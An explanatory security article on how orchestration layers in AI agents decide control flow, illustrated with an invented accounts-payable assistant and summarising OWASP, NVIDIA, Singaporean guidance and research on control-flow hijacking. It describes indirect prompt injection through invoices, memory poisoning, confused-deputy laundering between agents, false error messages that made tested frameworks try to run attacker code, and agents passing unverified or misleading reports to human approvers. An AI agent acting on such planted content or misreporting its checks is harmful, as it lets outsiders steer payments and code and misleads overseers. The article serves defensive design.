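# Orchestration and Control Flow in AI Agents, and Why They Matter for Security

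## What the orchestration layer of an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it work towards a goal by calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The orchestration layer, or orchestrator, is the part of the program that arranges the steps. It determines which step comes next, what information that step receives, which tools it may use and when the run stops. Ordinary code, the model or both can make these decisions.

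The orchestration layer matters for security because it directs how the agent uses all its tools. A stranger with no login for a company's payment system can usually still email the company. If an agent that can make payments reads the email, and its text can change the agent's next step, the stranger gains some influence over payments without breaking into anything. Reliability also depends on this layer, since an agent can fail without an attacker if it loses a figure between two steps or never registers that it has finished.

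### From one model call to an agent

An imaginary accounts office shows how the parts fit together. Suppliers email invoices to the company. For each invoice, a clerk finds the matching purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), compares the two, and prepares a payment.

A single model call helps the clerk only a little. They paste an invoice into a chat window, ask for the amount due and get back a line of text. The model has no access to the purchase order and cannot make payments.

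The company can add standing instructions, called a system prompt, that describe the job and its rules. The program places this text before every request. The company can also add tools. The program gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and the program runs the function and returns the result as text. The model never accesses the payment system directly.

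The orchestration layer also manages memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), separates short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists between runs. An accounts assistant might use long-term memory to note that a certain supplier always bills in two instalments.

A loop joins these parts:

```
context = instructions + request
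while not finished(context):                            # when to stop
    view    = select(context, memory)                   # what this step sees
    step    = choose_next(view)                         # which step comes next
    result  = run(step.tool, step.values, authority)    # which tool, with what authority
    context = context + result
```

Four of the six lines contain an orchestration decision. In many agents, `choose_next` is another call to the model, and `finished` checks whether the model's output marks the job as done. OWASP considers this use of a model to determine the application's control flow fundamental to an agent's autonomy. But a programmer can instead write `choose_next` as a fixed list of steps, and `finished` as a cap on the number of rounds or a test that every invoice has an outcome.

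The `select` line is easy to overlook, but it controls what each step receives. If the step that prepares a payment receives the whole email thread, every sentence in the thread can influence it. Passing only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, each in a checked format, keeps the supplier's prose out of that step, although a false amount might still reach it.

The authority a tool runs with is separate from the choice of tool. The same payment function could run under the clerk's own login or under a service account with rights over every supplier. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an addition to the company's map of AI security risks, recommends giving an agent the fewest privileges its work needs and adapting its use of them to each request.

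### The accounts assistant

The company now builds the agent. It gives the assistant five tools for reading the mailbox and its attachments, looking up a purchase order, looking up a supplier's record with its bank account number, preparing a payment, and sending an email. The assistant can prepare a payment, but a clerk has to release it.

In a normal run, the assistant opens an email, finds the order number on the invoice, fetches the purchase order, and compares quantities and prices. If they match, it takes the bank account from the supplier's record and drafts the payment. If they don't, it writes to the supplier or asks the clerk. Company staff maintain the purchase orders and supplier records, but anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox.

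What starts a run also matters. Google distinguishes commands that a user types from tasks that an agent starts automatically in response to an event. If the clerk types "process this week's invoices", the clerk has chosen when the run starts and may be watching it. If an incoming email triggers the assistant, an outsider chooses when the run starts, and it may finish before anybody in the office looks at it.

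### Control flow, data flow and untrusted content

Control flow is the sequence of steps, tool calls and handovers in a run, together with whatever decides that sequence. Data flow is the path information takes from where it enters the system to the steps and tool calls that use it. In the accounts assistant, control flow takes the run from the email to the purchase order to the payment draft, while data flow carries the invoice total from a PDF into the draft's amount field.

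A conventional invoice program keeps instructions and data fairly well apart. Data can affect which branch the program takes, so a total above some limit may lead it to ask for a manager's signature. But the programmer wrote that branch, and an invoice cannot add a new one. Attackers have sometimes made programs treat data as commands, most famously in database queries. Programmers can reliably prevent this in queries by sending the data through a channel that the database never interprets as a command.

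According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which reports on an OWASP survey, a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

Google advises developers to separate system instructions unambiguously from other input, often with special control tokens. Marking the boundary in the text is sensible, but whether the model follows it depends on what it learned in training, and no other mechanism enforces it. This makes the boundary a weaker security control than a database that does not execute values as commands.

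Because of this weakness, it matters who wrote each piece of text. Untrusted content is text or other input that someone other than the user or the operator (here, the company running the assistant) may have written. Content counts as untrusted because of its source, even though nearly all of the invoices may be honest. The email, the attachment, the file name and the supplier's reply to a query are all untrusted. The assistant's own summary of an email should also count as untrusted, since it can carry over whatever the email contained.

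Indirect prompt injection exploits the single stream. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Agentic Security*, by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the leads of OWASP's work on agents, contrasts this with direct injection, in which an attacker's own input to the model overrides the system prompt. The indirect form needs no access to the agent. For example, a supplier, or someone posing as one, can put text in an invoice that reads to the model like an instruction from the accounts office, then wait for the assistant to open it.

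Such an injection can alter either flow. Sotiropoulos notes that attackers may influence which tool an agent picks or the values it passes to the tool. If the hidden text makes the assistant send the supplier list to an outside address, it has added a step that the task didn't call for. This is control-flow hijacking, the use of untrusted content to change which tools or agents a system calls next. If the text instead makes the assistant put a different account number into an otherwise normal payment draft, the sequence of steps looks normal but the money goes to the wrong place. A defence that protects only the sequence will miss this second attack. An invoice that states a false price is ordinary fraud rather than injection, and the comparison with the purchase order is meant to catch it.

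Long-term memory carries data from one run to later ones. Google warns that malicious data, once stored in an agent's memory, can make an attack persistent. If the assistant saves a sentence from a March invoice as a note about the supplier, that sentence can return to the model in May, during a run that opens no suspicious email.

OWASP's rankings give some idea of how seriously practitioners take prompt injection. It ranks first in the organisation's 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It also plays a part in six of the ten categories in OWASP's separate list for agents, Help Net Security reports. Both lists are practitioners' classifications and do not measure how often the attack succeeds.

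### Reasoning, protocols and permissions

People use "orchestration" loosely, and the word runs into three neighbouring things.

The concept closest to orchestration is the model's own reasoning. When an assistant's model works out that an invoice for 40 chairs does not match an order for 14, that is reasoning. Orchestration supplies both documents and determines what happens to the model's conclusion. The distinction is clear when code fixes the steps, but less clear when the model's output directly becomes the next step, because the model is then doing part of the orchestrator's job. Even then, the surrounding code still determines what the model sees and whether to carry out its request. Google also separates a "reasoning core" from "orchestration", but it uses "orchestration" for memory, tools, reference content and auxiliary models, and places the planning of steps in the reasoning core.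 Its terms therefore don't correspond directly to those in OWASP's guides.

OWASP describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standardised interface that connects an agent to a tool. A comparable standard, Agent2Agent, covers messages between agents. Both can set the format of requests and replies, but the orchestrator still controls whether a tool is called and how its answer is used.

The permission system decides what a given credential may do. The company's payment software will accept a draft from the assistant's account and refuse one from a supplier, regardless of what the model has written. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "Never pay a supplier who is not in the register", is not enforced in this way, because it is only more text for the model to process. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers not to rely on hidden prompts or tool descriptions as the only control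 over authorisation.

Even a real permission rule is open to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them. In OWASP's example, an attacker gets an agent that is allowed to run database queries to run one that the attacker could not run directly. In the accounts office, the supplier has no right to prepare payments, but the assistant does. If the supplier's text leads the assistant to prepare one, the payment software receives a valid request from a valid account and has no means of checking who prompted it. OWASP adds that restrictions can hold individually but fail in combination, because an agent may chain permitted tools in a sequence that nobody anticipated.

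An example from Sotiropoulos shows how orchestration differs from the communication protocol and the permission system. An agent connects through MCP to a tool for GitHub, a site that hosts software code. An attacker manipulates the tool's output so that it suggests follow-up actions. The agent treats the suggestion as guidance and performs the actions with its own authorised credentials, possibly leaking data or deleting a code repository. The protocol delivers the message correctly, and the permission system correctly recognises the credentials. The failure is in the orchestration layer, which lets a tool's output determine the next step.

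### Orchestration in OWASP's list of components

Security guidance for agents has begun to examine this layer separately. In July 2025 OWASP published its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0*, a technical companion to its earlier work on threats, for people who build and defend agents. The guide divides an agent into six key components, the second of which (KC2) is orchestration, also called "control flow". SecurityCareers.help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier*, a summary for heads of security, lists the six components and their threats. The middle column below applies them to the accounts assistant.

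| Component | In the accounts assistant | Threats that OWASP assigns |
|---|---|---|
| KC1 Language model | The model that reads invoices | Cascading hallucinations, intent breaking, misaligned behaviours, human manipulation |
| KC2 Orchestration | The loop and its four decisions | Intent breaking, repudiation, identity spoofing, overwhelming the human in the loop, rogue agents |
| KC3 Reasoning and planning | The way it breaks "process the invoices" into steps | Propagated hallucinations, manipulation of goals, untraceable decisions |
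| KC4 Memory | Saved notes on suppliers | Memory poisoning, privilege compromise, amplified hallucinations |
| KC5 Tool integration | The connections to mailbox, records and payments | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, unexpected code execution |
| KC6 Operational environment | The mail, database and payment systems it acts on | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, unexpected code execution |

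Intent breaking means diverting the agent from the goal its user set, for instance by making it forward invoices instead of checking them. Indirect prompt injection is one way to do this. Repudiation means there is no adequate record to trace an action to its cause. If the log records that the assistant drafted a payment but not which email it had read beforehand, nobody can tell whether the clerk, the supplier or a mistake caused the draft.

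Identity spoofing tricks an agent about who is making a request. For example, the agent may treat an email signed with the finance director's name as a real instruction from the director. The problem grows in systems with several agents, because an agent may receive instructions from another agent and has to judge whether the sender is genuine.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when a loop asks for it at every trivial step. A clerk who releases payments and has already approved two hundred requests will probably not read the next one closely. Sotiropoulos describes a related failure that doesn't depend on a large number of requests. A poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's check of the policy requirements, the assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified them, and a finance operator relies on that report to approve a fraudulent payment. The orchestrator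 asked for approval at the right point but showed the operator only the agent's own account of the facts.

A rogue agent is one that has drifted from its purpose or fallen under someone else's control but continues to act inside the system. SecurityCareers.help connects this threat especially with multi-agent systems, where a rogue agent can keep receiving work and passing on results.

In this summary, identity spoofing, overloading of human reviewers and rogue agents appear only under orchestration. This makes sense because each concerns the relations between participants (who gave the order, who approves it, which agents take part), which are hard to see in a single model call or tool. The other threats are assigned less neatly. Intent breaking is listed under both the model and orchestration, and again under planning as goal manipulation. Tool misuse is not listed under orchestration (KC2),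 although a hijacked loop that drafts a false payment is misusing a tool because of a bad decision made in the loop. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist of places to look than as a way to sort incidents by cause.

According to SecurityCareers.help, the guide also recommends that designers explicitly separate the part of a system that generates control flow from the part that processes untrusted data. How far they can separate the two depends on who writes `choose_next`. OWASP describes a range from hardcoded steps, through workflows constrained by code, to fully conversational systems whose decisions are based purely on interactions and the model's reasoning.

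## Who chooses the next step: fixed workflows and model-directed agents

OWASP's range from hardcoded steps to free conversation is easier to use when divided into three kinds of control. In a fixed workflow, a programmer codes the steps and their order before the run begins. In a routed workflow, the programmer still writes every branch, but a model chooses among them at preset points. In a model-directed loop, the model chooses each next step and when to stop.

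A fixed workflow may call a model at every step. The model's output affects the next step's input but not which step runs next.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems in much the same way. NVIDIA uses four levels to model threats, and the top three correspond to the three kinds of control.

| NVIDIA's level | What happens after a request | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Inference API | One call to one model | None, since there is no next step to choose |
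| 1 Deterministic system | Several model calls, in an order that neither the user's input nor the models' output can change | Fixed workflow |
| 2 Weakly autonomous system | At fixed points, a model determines whether or how to call tools or make further model calls | Routed workflow |
| 3 Fully autonomous system | A model freely calls tools and other models, revises its plan and chooses when to return control to the user | Model-directed loop |

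Under NVIDIA's definition, a workflow is not Level 1 if its path depends on a model's output, even when code chooses the branch. Suppose a model reads the total from a PDF invoice, and code sends the invoice to a manager if that total is above £10,000. A supplier who can get the model to misread the total can also influence who checks the invoice, so it makes sense for a security review to treat this as a routed workflow.

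### The accounts assistant, built three ways

The accounts office could build its assistant in any of these ways. In code, they differ by only a few lines:

```
# Fixed workflow
for step in [read_email, extract_fields, fetch_order,
             compare, fetch_supplier, draft_payment]:
    run(step)

# Routed workflow
branch = model_picks(email, ["invoice", "query", "other"])
for step in steps_for[branch]:
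    run(step)

# Model-directed loop
while not model_marks_done(context):
    context = context + run(model_picks_any_tool(context))
```

In the fixed version, every email goes through the same six steps. A model extracts the order number, quantities and total, and ordinary code compares them with the purchase order. The clerk then receives a draft payment with the comparison attached and rejects it if the figures don't match. This version is predictable but inflexible. An email that asks about a late payment goes through the same invoice steps and produces a draft with blank fields. An invoice that covers two purchase orders fails because the code fetches only one.

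The routed version begins with a model sorting emails into invoices, payment queries and everything else. Invoices follow the six steps above. Queries go to a branch that looks up the order and drafts a reply, and the rest go to the clerk. A supplier might word an invoice so that the model misclassifies it as a query, but the query branch has no payment tool, so the worst result is an inappropriate reply. The programmer can add more routing points, for example after the comparison, where a model could judge whether a mismatch is small enough to settle by email.

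In the model-directed version, the model receives the clerk's request and the five tools, but no list of steps. Given an invoice for two orders, it can look up both, search the mailbox for a message about a split delivery, and write to the supplier if something is still missing, without anyone having planned for that case. But it can also email someone straight after opening an attachment, or prepare a payment without fetching a purchase order. An instruction in the system prompt may make these actions rare, but the code doesn't prevent them.

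### Six design patterns

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, for organisations that own agent systems. Its six design patterns are sequential, parallel, loop, reason-and-act, coordinator and swarm. These names describe how steps connect, which doesn't always determine who chooses the next step.

In sequential and parallel systems, code determines the next step. In a sequential system, each step's output becomes the next step's input, as in the fixed version of the accounts assistant. In a parallel system, code starts several steps at once and waits for all of them. One step might compare prices while another looks for a duplicate invoice number and a third checks the supplier's record. The system then combines the results. If a model does this, text from one step can affect how the model interprets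 the other results.

The loop pattern repeats some work until the result passes a test, so who chooses the next step depends on who applies the test. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) includes companies' descriptions of their own systems in its guidance, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). One describes an agent that the Singaporean company Cyber Sierra built to answer security questionnaires. The agent revises its output until it passes two checks, one by a model acting as judge and one by numerical measures such as relevance. The system ends the attempt if the output hasn't passed both within three rounds. The judge model therefore helps determine whether the loop continues, but it can't extend the three-round limit.

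NVIDIA places systems with cycles at Level 3 because a cycle can in theory produce an infinite number of paths. But if a loop is capped at three rounds and the steps in each round are fixed, a reviewer can write it out as a sequence of at most three repetitions and inspect that.

Reason-and-act (ReAct) is the usual form of a model-directed loop. The model works out what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Code still determines which tools are available and may cap the number of rounds, but the model chooses each step.

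In the coordinator pattern, one agent splits up a task and gives the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. IMDA calls the coordinating agent a supervisor and notes that it can call the others as if they were tools. The supervisor's model normally chooses which agent works next. A programmer could instead write a fixed rule that assigns each type of task to a particular sub-agent, so that code makes the choice.

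A swarm has no coordinator. Its agents work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed. Each agent's model decides its own handovers, so a reviewer can't find the full path in one place. IMDA suggests sequential designs for well-defined tasks and swarms for open-ended ones that benefit from several lines of inquiry.

Many real systems mix patterns. PwC Singapore's tool for drafting internal reports, another of IMDA's examples, runs three agents mainly in sequence but has feedback loops for retrieving more material or restructuring a draft. Calling the whole system "sequential" would leave out these loops, which need the closest look.

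### Counting the paths

A practical advantage of fixed and routed workflows is that they can have few enough paths for a reviewer to inspect them all. Suppose a workflow has three routing points with three branches at each. A run takes one branch at every point, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths. At ten minutes per path, a reviewer could inspect all of them in four and a half hours.

Now suppose a model makes eight free choices among ten tools and can reuse tools. This gives 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences. At ten minutes each, one person working without a break would need about 1,900 years. The count also includes only tool names, so two payments to different accounts appear as the same sequence, even though the account may be all that distinguishes an attack from a legitimate payment.

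Short runs and small toolsets greatly reduce the number of possible paths. The accounts assistant's five tools allow 390,625 sequences of eight calls but only 625 sequences of four. Routed workflows can also become hard to review, since ten routing points with three branches each produce 59,049 paths. NVIDIA is right that a reviewer can in principle list all the paths at Level 2, but if a company keeps adding branches, its reviewers may not do so in practice.

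A reviewer may not have to read every path, though. The main security question is whether something an outsider wrote can reach a step that does damage, and a map of the steps and their connections can answer that without listing every path. For the routed assistant, the map shows that queries never reach the payment tool. For the model-directed assistant, any tool can follow any other, so the mailbox connects to payments, outgoing email and everything else. Establishing this takes about a minute, but it gives the designer almost no useful information. I think that lack of information is a bigger obstacle than the 100 million sequences.

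NVIDIA therefore recommends different controls at each level. At Level 1, the designer traces the data by hand and orders the steps so that untrusted data stays out of sensitive tools. At Level 2, the designer lists the data flows and isolates or cleans the data in the risky ones. Rearranging the steps rarely works at Level 3, so the controls have to operate during the run. NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when the agent retrieves it and, where possible, using taint tracing. Taint tracing marks a run as having received untrusted data, then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. If neither is possible, the last resort is manual approval for every potentially sensitive tool.

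### Mapping a client-onboarding workflow

CSA recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit it. One example in the addendum is an automated client-onboarding system. The map below applies the method to an invented firm that follows a fixed order of steps to open accounts for businesses.

| Step | How an applicant could affect it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant uploads company documents | The applicant wrote or chose them | Treat all of them as untrusted |
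| 2. A model extracts the owners' names | Hidden text could make the model leave out an owner | Compare the names with an official register |
| 3. Code searches a sanctions list for the names | A missing or false name produces a clean result | Search for the names in the register as well |
| 4. A model writes a risk summary | Hidden text could make the summary too favourable | Give the model checked fields instead of the documents |
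| 5. An employee approves or rejects the applicant | The employee may rely on a misleading summary | Show the employee the documents and search results |
| 6. Code opens the account | A wrong approval leads to a wrong account | Accept approval only from the employee's own login |

The sanctions search in step 3 uses a name from the applicant's documents, so it can return a correct result for the wrong person. A reviewer could easily miss this and mark the result as trustworthy because the applicant can't edit the sanctions list.

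If the firm used a model-directed loop, the reviewer would also have to check whether the agent could skip each row. Someone might claim in an uploaded letter that another department had already completed the sanctions check, and the model might therefore go straight to the summary. The fixed version runs the check regardless of what is in the letter.

According to IMDA, Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read customers' tax filings, property documents and similar records, and to draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they carry out narrow extraction, drafting and checking tasks. People review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and they also validate the final memo. The agents make no onboarding decisions.

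In this system, the customer's text can influence everything up to the memo, which a person reviews before the decision. The value of that review depends heavily on how carefully the person reads. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take, because very few overrides or very quick approvals can be signs of rubber-stamping.

### Does less model control mean less exposure?

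It is tempting to conclude that a system becomes less exposed as the model's control over its path shrinks. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs a way to get data into the system and a harmful effect that the data can trigger.
2. When a model chooses the next step, text it reads can influence that choice.
3. Each choice that moves from code to a model therefore gives an attacker more harmful effects to trigger.
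4. People can review the paths of a fixed or routed workflow in advance and remove the dangerous ones.

Premise 1 is NVIDIA's account of what an attack requires, and there is little to dispute in it. Premise 2 follows because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream.

Premise 3 is too strong because it ignores which options the model can choose from. An attacker who controls a choice between two harmless branches gains very little. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools, and considers misinformation the main danger when an agent has no tool for sensitive or physical actions, however complex the workflow. It states that more autonomy does not inherently increase risk, but makes behaviour less predictable, so the effect of untrusted data is harder to assess.

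IMDA seems to disagree, since it lists autonomy among the factors that make harm more likely. This is partly because IMDA's assessment also covers an agent's own mistakes, which unpredictable behaviour makes more likely, while NVIDIA is concerned with attackers. IMDA also separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. A fair test of the argument has to keep that range constant, because an agent that freely browses public web pages but can only write a summary is probably less dangerous than a fixed workflow that pays suppliers.

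Premise 4 is true, but it describes an opportunity. A company gains little from having only 27 paths if nobody inspects them.

The argument is weaker still when a fixed workflow contains one careless line of code. Suppose the programmer takes the supplier's bank account number from the invoice instead of the supplier's record. A forger learns of a real purchase order and sends a plausible invoice with a different account number. The model extracts the number correctly, the quantities and prices match, every step runs in the intended order, and the clerk receives a draft that would pay the forger. Fixing the order of the steps doesn't prevent this attack because the forger doesn't need to change it. The next section explains how attackers can sometimes do more than this to systems with a fixed order of steps.

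The remedy is to change the data flow so that the account number comes from the supplier's record and never from an email. The fixed order makes this easier, because the programmer has only one path to trace. The record also needs protection, because the forger will start by changing the supplier's bank details if an email is enough to do so.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a stricter version of this idea to payroll, according to IMDA. Its payroll agent receives reference codes for employees instead of their bank details, which stay in an isolated hardware environment. The human resources director also caps the total transfer before each monthly run. Both measures would work with either a fixed workflow or a model-directed loop.

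Another problem arises when nobody can know the steps in advance. Suppose the connection between the accounts system and the bank starts to fail. The cause might be an expired password, a changed file format or an outage, and each clue determines where to look next. A fixed workflow can check the common causes, but it has to stop if none of them fits. Adding a branch for every possibility produces the unmanageable routed workflow described earlier. Giving the model less control might reduce exposure here, but partly because the job would be left unfinished.

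Dayos, a business-automation company, limits what its agent can do on its own. IMDA describes how the company sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. About 30% of tickets, including failed connections between systems, go to a reason-and-act loop. The agent checks logs, queries connected systems and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before it runs. Another 60%, such as password resets, go through a simpler exchange in which the agent proposes an action and the user confirms it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

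The agent therefore has the most freedom over its steps where it can't make changes alone. Someone who plants misleading text in a log might still steer the diagnosis, and the engineer might believe it. Dayos describes a workable arrangement but gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from its account how well the arrangement works. Another option is to have the model write its plan before it reads anything untrusted, which a later section covers.

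A narrower version of the argument still holds. If the tools and data stay the same, taking choices away from a model prevents attacks that depend on adding, skipping or reordering steps, but not attacks that put a false value into a step the system was going to run anyway.

### What builders do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how teams build agents for real users. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots, and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

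Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows with task sequences defined beforehand. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each subtask but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team ran the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with rigorous automated checks on the results.

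Survey respondents reported how many steps their agents run before a person intervenes. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% ran at most 10 steps (the paper also gives this as fewer than 10) and 47% ran fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps because of the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and response time.

The 68% figure is about how many steps an agent runs before stopping, though people sometimes read it as the share of agents with fixed workflows. A model-directed loop might stop for approval after three steps, and a fixed workflow might run 20 without stopping. The interviews are better evidence about who chooses the next step, although they covered only 20 teams.

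The researchers also found their first interviewees through professional contacts and distributed the survey partly through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68% figure. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and builders with newer models may choose differently.

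The teams in the study chose structured workflows mainly for control and reliability, and they put correct output ahead of security. The study does not show that they chose these workflows to stop attackers, though the same choices sometimes improved security, for example when an agent could only read from a system. The survey also found that 52% of the deployed agents mainly served internal employees, so many of them may have had less contact with hostile outsiders than a supplier mailbox would.

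The company examples in IMDA's 2026 framework are more recent but more selective, since companies contributed them to illustrate good practice. IMDA describes most business deployments as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy, and the examples from PwC and OCBC fit that description. Other examples give models more autonomy. Tencent's CodeBuddy, for instance, can plan, write, test and deploy software, though by default it needs human approval for actions such as editing files and running commands.

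Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them as much information as possible. It was more cautious with its first agent for outsiders, which gets a selected dataset. Employees vet messages from third parties before the agent sees them.

### Putting the procedure in code

IMDA's advice is close to what most of the interviewed teams already did. For process-driven tasks, IMDA recommends defining standard operating procedures that constrain the agent, instead of letting the agent define every step. IMDA also says that deterministic workflows suit some uses better than agents do.

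An instruction in the system prompt can't guarantee that the accounts assistant fetches the purchase order before it prepares a payment. If the company writes that sequence into the program, nothing in an invoice can remove that step. For this reason, IMDA recommends building required sequences into the workflow, and it generally prefers deterministic limits for higher-risk actions. It allows model-based safeguards where fixed rules work badly, such as in detecting harmful content that can take many forms.

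IMDA's description of autonomy blurs this distinction a little, because it treats an agent instructed to follow a detailed procedure as less autonomous than one that uses its own judgement. That reasonably describes how the agent will usually behave. Under NVIDIA's definitions, however, an agent that can depart from its instructions and call any tool is still at Level 3, and a reviewer should count its possible paths as if there were no written procedure.

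## How untrusted content can redirect an agent's control flow

The forger in the previous section changed a bank account number but left the order of steps alone. An attacker can do more if the text a system reads also influences what the system does next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) defines this attack for multi-agent systems and tests it on three prominent open-source frameworks. In many runs, the system executed code that would have given a stranger control of the user's computer. This happened even with a model that never executed such code when a user openly asked for it.

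### A run as a trace of actions

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections between them. An action trace lists what each agent did during a run, and in what order. The output of each action influences which action is chosen next.

Suppose the accounts office splits its assistant into a coordinator, a mail reader, a records agent and a payments agent. The mail reader opens a legitimate attachment, d, in a normal run and an attacker's attachment, d′, in a hijacked run.

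```
normal run
  coordinator → mail reader opens d
              → coordinator → records agent checks the order
              → coordinator → payments agent drafts the payment

hijacked run
  coordinator → mail reader opens d′
              → steps that the attacker specified
```

A control-flow hijacking attack is an input, such as d′, that replaces the rest of the trace with actions the attacker chooses. The two runs are identical until the mail reader opens the attachment, so checking the user's request or the coordinator's first step would not reveal the attack.

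Under this formal definition, the redirection lasts until the end of the run. The looser definition earlier also covers shorter redirections. If the assistant sends one extra email and then finishes the invoice normally, only the looser definition applies. The office would probably find that attack harder to notice because the invoice still gets processed.

### False reports to the orchestrator

Agents in such a system exchange both content, such as an invoice total or an email summary, and coordination messages. The coordination messages are the status reports, error messages and progress notes that an orchestrator uses to choose the next step. Triedman and colleagues call these messages metadata and point out that they can influence control flow even in a system that properly secures its content.

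The attack works by making content look like a coordination message. An attachment contains text that resembles an error report. The mail reader opens the attachment and accurately passes on what it found. The coordinator receives this as a report from one of its own sub-agents that the step has failed and that another agent must act before the task can continue. It calls that agent, so the attacker has chosen the next step without communicating with the coordinator directly.

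A coordinator that ignored errors would be safe from this attack but nearly useless, because files are sometimes locked and links do break. Much of a model-directed system's value comes from its ability to find another route when the first one fails, and the attack relies on that ability. A false error presents an extra step as the way to finish the user's task, which may be why models that reject an obviously foreign instruction accept this one. The experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

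### Two confused deputies

Triedman and colleagues classify the attack as a case of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every permission was correct, but the compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had chosen.

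The hijacked accounts system has two such deputies, the mail reader and the coordinator. The mail reader can't make payments, but the coordinator trusts its reports, so the attacker first uses that trust to redirect the coordinator. The coordinator then uses its own right to call the payments agent. As with a single agent, the resulting request looks legitimate. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's requests through trusted agents.

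*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a newer orchestrator relied on a sub-agent's report in the same way. A user asked for more disk space, and the orchestrator gave the whole job to a sub-agent. The system displayed the sub-agent as a frontier model but ran it on a different one. The sub-agent ran a poisoned cleaning script and reported how much space it had recovered. The orchestrator accepted the report without inspecting the script or asking another agent to verify the result. One run doesn't show how often orchestrators do this.

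### Jailbreaks, injections and hijacks

The victim of a hijack is the user, who may have only asked for a summary of a web page. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users is aimed at jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden output from the model.

Indirect prompt injection closely resembles control-flow hijacking because the attacker plants instructions in content in both cases. Triedman and colleagues define injection as an attack on one agent's reasoning and hijacking as an attack on the coordination between agents. They also distinguish "prompt infection", in which injected text copies itself from agent to agent. In 2024 work they cite, Lee and Tiwari used prompt infection to get multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions in more than 80% of cases.

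I find the line between injection and hijacking less firm than the paper makes it. The false error in the paper's main example includes a clear directive, so a critic could call it an ordinary injection that is better disguised. Settling this would require giving the same false error to a single agent with the same tools and comparing the results, which the paper's baselines don't do. The classification matters less to a designer than the fact that filtering what each agent reads from outside is not enough if nobody checks what the agents then report to one another.

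### Testing AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

The researchers chose frameworks that people could install and use with little configuration, and changed the defaults as little as possible. They tested five orchestrators:

- AutoGen's Magentic-One has a central model that chooses the next agent and keeps a ledger of the task's progress.
- AutoGen's Selector also has a central model but no ledger.
- AutoGen's Round-Robin gives each agent a turn in a preset order.
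- CrewAI's default orchestrator delegates work to sub-agents.
- MetaGPT's Data Interpreter writes and runs code in a notebook.

The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models didn't work with CrewAI. In the main attack, a user asked the system to look at a web page that contained a false error. The error led the system to another file and eventually caused it to try to run the attacker's code. The researchers altered the code-running agent to record these attempts instead of carrying them out.

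The tests covered three formats for the false error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials of each combination. This makes about 60 runs for each pairing of orchestrator and model, so a result near 60% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The table gives the share of runs in which the main attack succeeded.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of these results | Average printed in the paper |
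|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

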